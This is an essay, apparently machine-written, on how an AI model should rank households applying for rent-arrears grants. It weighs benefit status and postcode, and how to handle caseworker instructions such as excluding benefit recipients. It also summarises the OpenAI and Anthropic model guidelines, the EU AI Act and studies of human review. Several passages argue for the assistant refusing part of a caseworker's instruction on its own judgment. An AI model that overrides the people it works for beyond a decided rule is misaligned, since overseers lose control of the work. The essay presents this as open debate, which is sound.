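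The assistant should use benefit status only to answer a stated question, such as how long the income will last, which US credit law also permits lenders to ask. A benefit that stops in two months counts against a borrower because it makes a loan riskier, but it counts in favour of a household seeking rent relief because it makes eviction more likely. The assistant can also fairly ask whether a benefit office is already paying off the arrears.

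If the money is only for people who live in a certain area, the assistant should use postcode to check that each household qualifies, and then ignore it. Postcode could also be used in the ranking, because the rule gives priority to households at risk of eviction. If landlords in one district evict twice as often as those elsewhere, living there does predict eviction. This use might be worth considering for a national scheme with 400,000 applicants and little other information. With 40 applicants, the caseworker can find out whether each landlord has gone to court, so the assistant doesn't have to rank households by what happens to their neighbours.

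The assistant should not guess someone's ethnicity from a surname or the wording of a letter. If the council wants to favour disabled tenants or families with young children, it can put that in the rule and ask every applicant about it. The name of a benefit sometimes reveals a disability, in which case the assistant should use only the benefit's amount and end date.

### Two pairs of households

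Households A and B each have €1,400 a month, pay €700 in rent and owe €2,100. Neither landlord has gone to court. A lives on warehouse wages and B on a disability benefit. On these facts they should rank equally, but further facts could change that.

| New fact | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Tie |
| B's benefit ends in two months | B ranks higher |
| A's job contract ends in two months | A ranks higher |
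| A benefit office is already paying off B's arrears | A ranks higher |

The second and third rows show why the assistant needs end dates for wages as well as benefits. If the council records end dates only for benefits, an end date can move B up the ranking but never A.

C and D should also tie if they differ only in their postcodes, one in the east of the town and one in the west. If D's postcode area crosses the town boundary, the assistant needs the full address to check that D is eligible, but should not use it to rank D. If C's landlord is known to sue after two missed payments, that is relevant, but it is a fact about the landlord and would count equally on the other side of town.

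If households A and B tie for the last grant, the assistant should report the tie and let the caseworker look for more facts or draw lots. A language model asked for a ranking will readily produce a complete order, and it may separate A from B using a field it was supposed to ignore. The caseworker can check for this by swapping "wages" and "benefit" in a copy of the spreadsheet, shuffling the rows and running the ranking again. If A and B change places, their order depended on something irrelevant.

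### "Leave out people on benefits"

Suppose the caseworker adds this instruction. Of the 32 households under the ceiling, 18 live on benefits, including seven of the top ten under the written rule. Leaving out those 18 would send seven of the ten grants to households that the rule ranks eleventh or lower.

The caseworker may have an innocent reason. Perhaps the benefits office has its own fund for arrears, and the caseworker wants to avoid paying the same debt twice. The assistant should ask. If that is the reason, it should exclude only the households that can get money from the other fund, which might be six of the 18.

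If she says that people on benefits will only fall behind again, she is judging each of them by what others have done, and the council's rule doesn't authorize that. French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability, so the exclusion is probably also illegal unless the council can justify it. The assistant should tell her that it won't apply the exclusion and offer to rank all 32 households under the written rule. It should not restore the benefit recipients without telling her, because she would then believe the list followed her instruction. It should also refuse requests that would exclude them indirectly, such as ranking only people with payslips.

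The law would be less clear in England, where the Equality Act does not make receiving benefits a protected characteristic. If 11 of the 18 receive a disability benefit, the exclusion might still be indirect discrimination against disabled people, but the assistant can't determine that from a spreadsheet. It can point out that the instruction conflicts with the council's own rule.

The case is hardest when the council itself has adopted the exclusion and a court would probably uphold it. The assistant should then report that seven of the ten grants would go to different households, and follow the rule if the council confirms it. This is a close call because the exclusion would still be a bad policy, but tenants can challenge a public rule and voters can change it.

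### "Rank by who is most likely to repay"

Grants aren't repaid, so the assistant needs an explanation of this instruction before it can follow it. If the council has turned the grants into loans, ability to repay is a fair consideration, and the assistant can use the amount and duration of each household's income but not its source. The change would still nearly reverse the list, so the council should decide whether to make it, not the caseworker. A household with €1,750 a month and €500 of arrears is more likely to repay a loan than one with €900 a month and €3,000 of arrears, but the second is closer to losing its home.

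She may instead mean that the money should go where it will save a tenancy, which is a better idea than her wording suggests. Suppose one household owes €9,000 and has an 80 percent chance of eviction, which a €1,500 grant would reduce to 70 percent. Another owes €1,500 and has a 50 percent chance, which the same grant would reduce to 10 percent. Ten grants to households like the first would prevent one eviction on average, while ten to households like the second would prevent four.

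The written rule favours the first household because it ranks by risk, not by how much a grant reduces the risk. The assistant should point this out, since the council may not have noticed the difference. But it shouldn't change the ranking on its own, because the percentages are guesses and the council may have decided that the people in most danger deserve a chance.

### No criteria at all

If the caseworker writes only "pick ten", the assistant should ask which policy to apply rather than invent one. If she doesn't know, it can produce two lists of ten, one ranked by months of rent owed and the other by income, with the rule written at the top of each. If five households appear on both lists, those five look like strong candidates under either rule, and whether the other ten are picked depends on a choice the council has yet to make. Two lists are more helpful than one because a single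 list would hide that choice.

### How much the assistant should decide

One position is that the assistant should follow any lawful rule the council sets. The best argument for it is accountability, because councillors answer to voters and a refused household can appeal against a published rule but hardly against a model's private weighing of its circumstances. But this argument supports following the council's rules, not every instruction a caseworker types, and the assistant often can't tell whether an instruction is lawful.

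If the assistant raises its concern in a sentence or two and then proceeds, the decision stays with the council. The caseworker may not have realised that her instruction changes seven of the ten names. But a warning she ignores doesn't help any household, and she will ignore warnings if every list comes with one.

The case for declining to exclude people on benefits depends on scale, because a model that refuses protects tenants everywhere it is used, while a clerk who refuses protects those of one town. A caseworker who still wants the exclusion then has to carry it out herself, which makes it clear who is responsible. But she can filter a column in a few seconds, so the refusal may not prevent the exclusion. Refusing the whole task would also delay ten grants while eviction dates approach, so the assistant should refuse only the exclusion.

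If the assistant notices that the household on €1,810 has a newborn baby and bailiffs coming on Monday, it should tell the caseworker and leave the decision to her. Some would let the assistant apply its own view of need, because rules are crude and a good caseworker would want to help this family. But models differ a lot in how much weight they give to hardship, so the family's chances would depend on which model the council had bought. Helping the family this way would also take the grant from a household that met every condition and would never learn why it lost.

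### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build on its models), then instructions from users. In the rent case, the council could be the developer and the caseworker the user, so the council's written rule would outrank her extra instruction.

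That edition has a root rule on fairness, which no customer can override. The model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When it helps with decisions, it should not discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless this is "legally or contextually required". OpenAI's example is a proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

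Under this rule, the easy cases are settled, so A and B should tie, and so should C and D. The rule doesn't list protected traits, so it leaves open whether benefit receipt is one. The exception is also loose, because a caseworker could argue that the context of a scheme for working tenants requires her to exclude people on benefits. The rule doesn't mention neutral criteria with unequal effects, such as a demand for payslips, although a payslip might count as an irrelevant detail.

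OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could cover the forty households, though it gives no guidance on what to do when their interests conflict.

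*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to bring up overlooked consequences, but not to treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. The same applies to developers' instructions. This is close to having the assistant raise its concern and then proceed, and it rules out ranking households by its own view of need. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The rent case would have been a better example than most, because each field is relevant to one question but not another.

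Mowshowitz also found OpenAI's "red lines" unchanged, including that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Excluding eighteen households in one town may not count as scaled, but doing the same in 500 towns surely would, and an assistant that sees one spreadsheet at a time cannot tell which is happening.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI explained that it gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This reasoning fails for rent relief because the households are not the assistant's users and can't apply to another council instead.

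### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, compares operators (business customers) to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow their unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even if it is unstated, but the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. An instruction to "leave out people on benefits" could have a legitimate reason, but it could also cause someone to lose their home, so Claude should probably ask before following it.

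Under the constitution, Claude must also never facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. On its face, this covers the caseworker, who is the user and isn't being discriminated against, but not the households. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people like the households indirect stakeholders, and gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes.

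The households therefore depend on broader parts of the constitution for protection. Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. When operators and users want conflicting things, Claude should generally follow the operator, unless doing so would cause significant harm to third parties. Claude should weigh how severe, widespread and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Anthropic also lists equal treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups and the rule of law among the values Claude should consider, but does not rank them.

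Eviction is severe and hard to reverse, which suggests that Claude should refuse to apply the exclusion where it is clearly illegal. Whether Claude should refuse where the exclusion is lawful but harsh is less certain. Whatever Claude does, ten households will get grants and 22 eligible ones will not, so "significant harm to third parties" would have to mean losing out for a bad reason, rather than just losing out. The constitution does not specify which reasons are bad when the law permits them.

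Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what someone instructs it to do, which is a good reason to ask for criteria when the caseworker gives none. If Claude declines part of the task, it should say so rather than deliver a worse result while implying that it did its best. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it should here, since the caseworker may have a good answer to them.

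### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance among these benefits. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, even when a private bank uses them, except those that detect financial fraud. The clause on benefits does not cover a charity that ranks tenants for its own grants without acting for a public authority.

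The Act exempts some systems on this list that only do preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of someone's economic situation, so the council is unlikely to get the exemption by claiming that its assistant only sorts a spreadsheet.

For a high-risk system, the provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The council, as the user of the system, has to:

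- assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system
- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, as banks must do for credit scoring.

A refused household can also ask the council to explain the part the system played in the decision.

A general-purpose assistant complicates this division of duties. If the council uses an assistant to rank benefit applicants, and its maker did not intend it for high-risk uses, the council may legally become the provider. It would then have to meet the testing and documentation duties too, which few small towns could do. A caseworker who pastes a spreadsheet into a chat window probably doesn't know that she might be making the council a provider.

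The Act's bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. On that timetable, tenants will have to rely on other laws until then. One is the data protection rule against solely automated decisions, which the EU court applied to a German credit score. If the caseworker simply approves the top ten, a tenant could argue that the assistant made the decision.

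### Whether a human reviewer would catch mistakes

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing or essential government services without human review. The AI Act also relies on human oversight, but a person who reviews a ranking may not correct its mistakes.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This low rate is discouraging, because the system would have to be extraordinarily good for so few results to need changing.

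Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when using a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that, in the same office, the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points.

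*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice. In one of them, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The effect did not appear among civil servants, but the researchers tested them shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, when they may have been unusually alert.

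The Allegheny workers had information that the score left out, because they had heard the details of the report. That seems to matter more than whether a human is formally in charge. A caseworker who sees only the same four columns as the assistant has no extra information for correcting its ranking, so she will tend to approve the list or change it on a hunch. She may also use the list to avoid blame. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) on Claude's constitution warns of this in military targeting, where people can blame outcomes on the AI. It argues that writing human rights into the constitution could protect people much better.

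She should read the files just below the cut-off as well as the top ten. If three of the assistant's top ten don't belong there, three households that do are among the other 30. Checking only the top ten may reveal the mistakes, but it won't show her who should replace them. She should also check the incomes of the eight households that the ceiling removed, in case the assistant misread a figure.

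Reading the ten borderline files, ranked sixth to fifteenth, takes about three hours and 20 minutes at 20 minutes each, and checking eight incomes at five minutes each takes another 40 minutes. She should rank the ten files herself before she looks at the assistant's ranking. Where the two rankings differ, she has a reason to call the tenant or the landlord and find out who has a court date.
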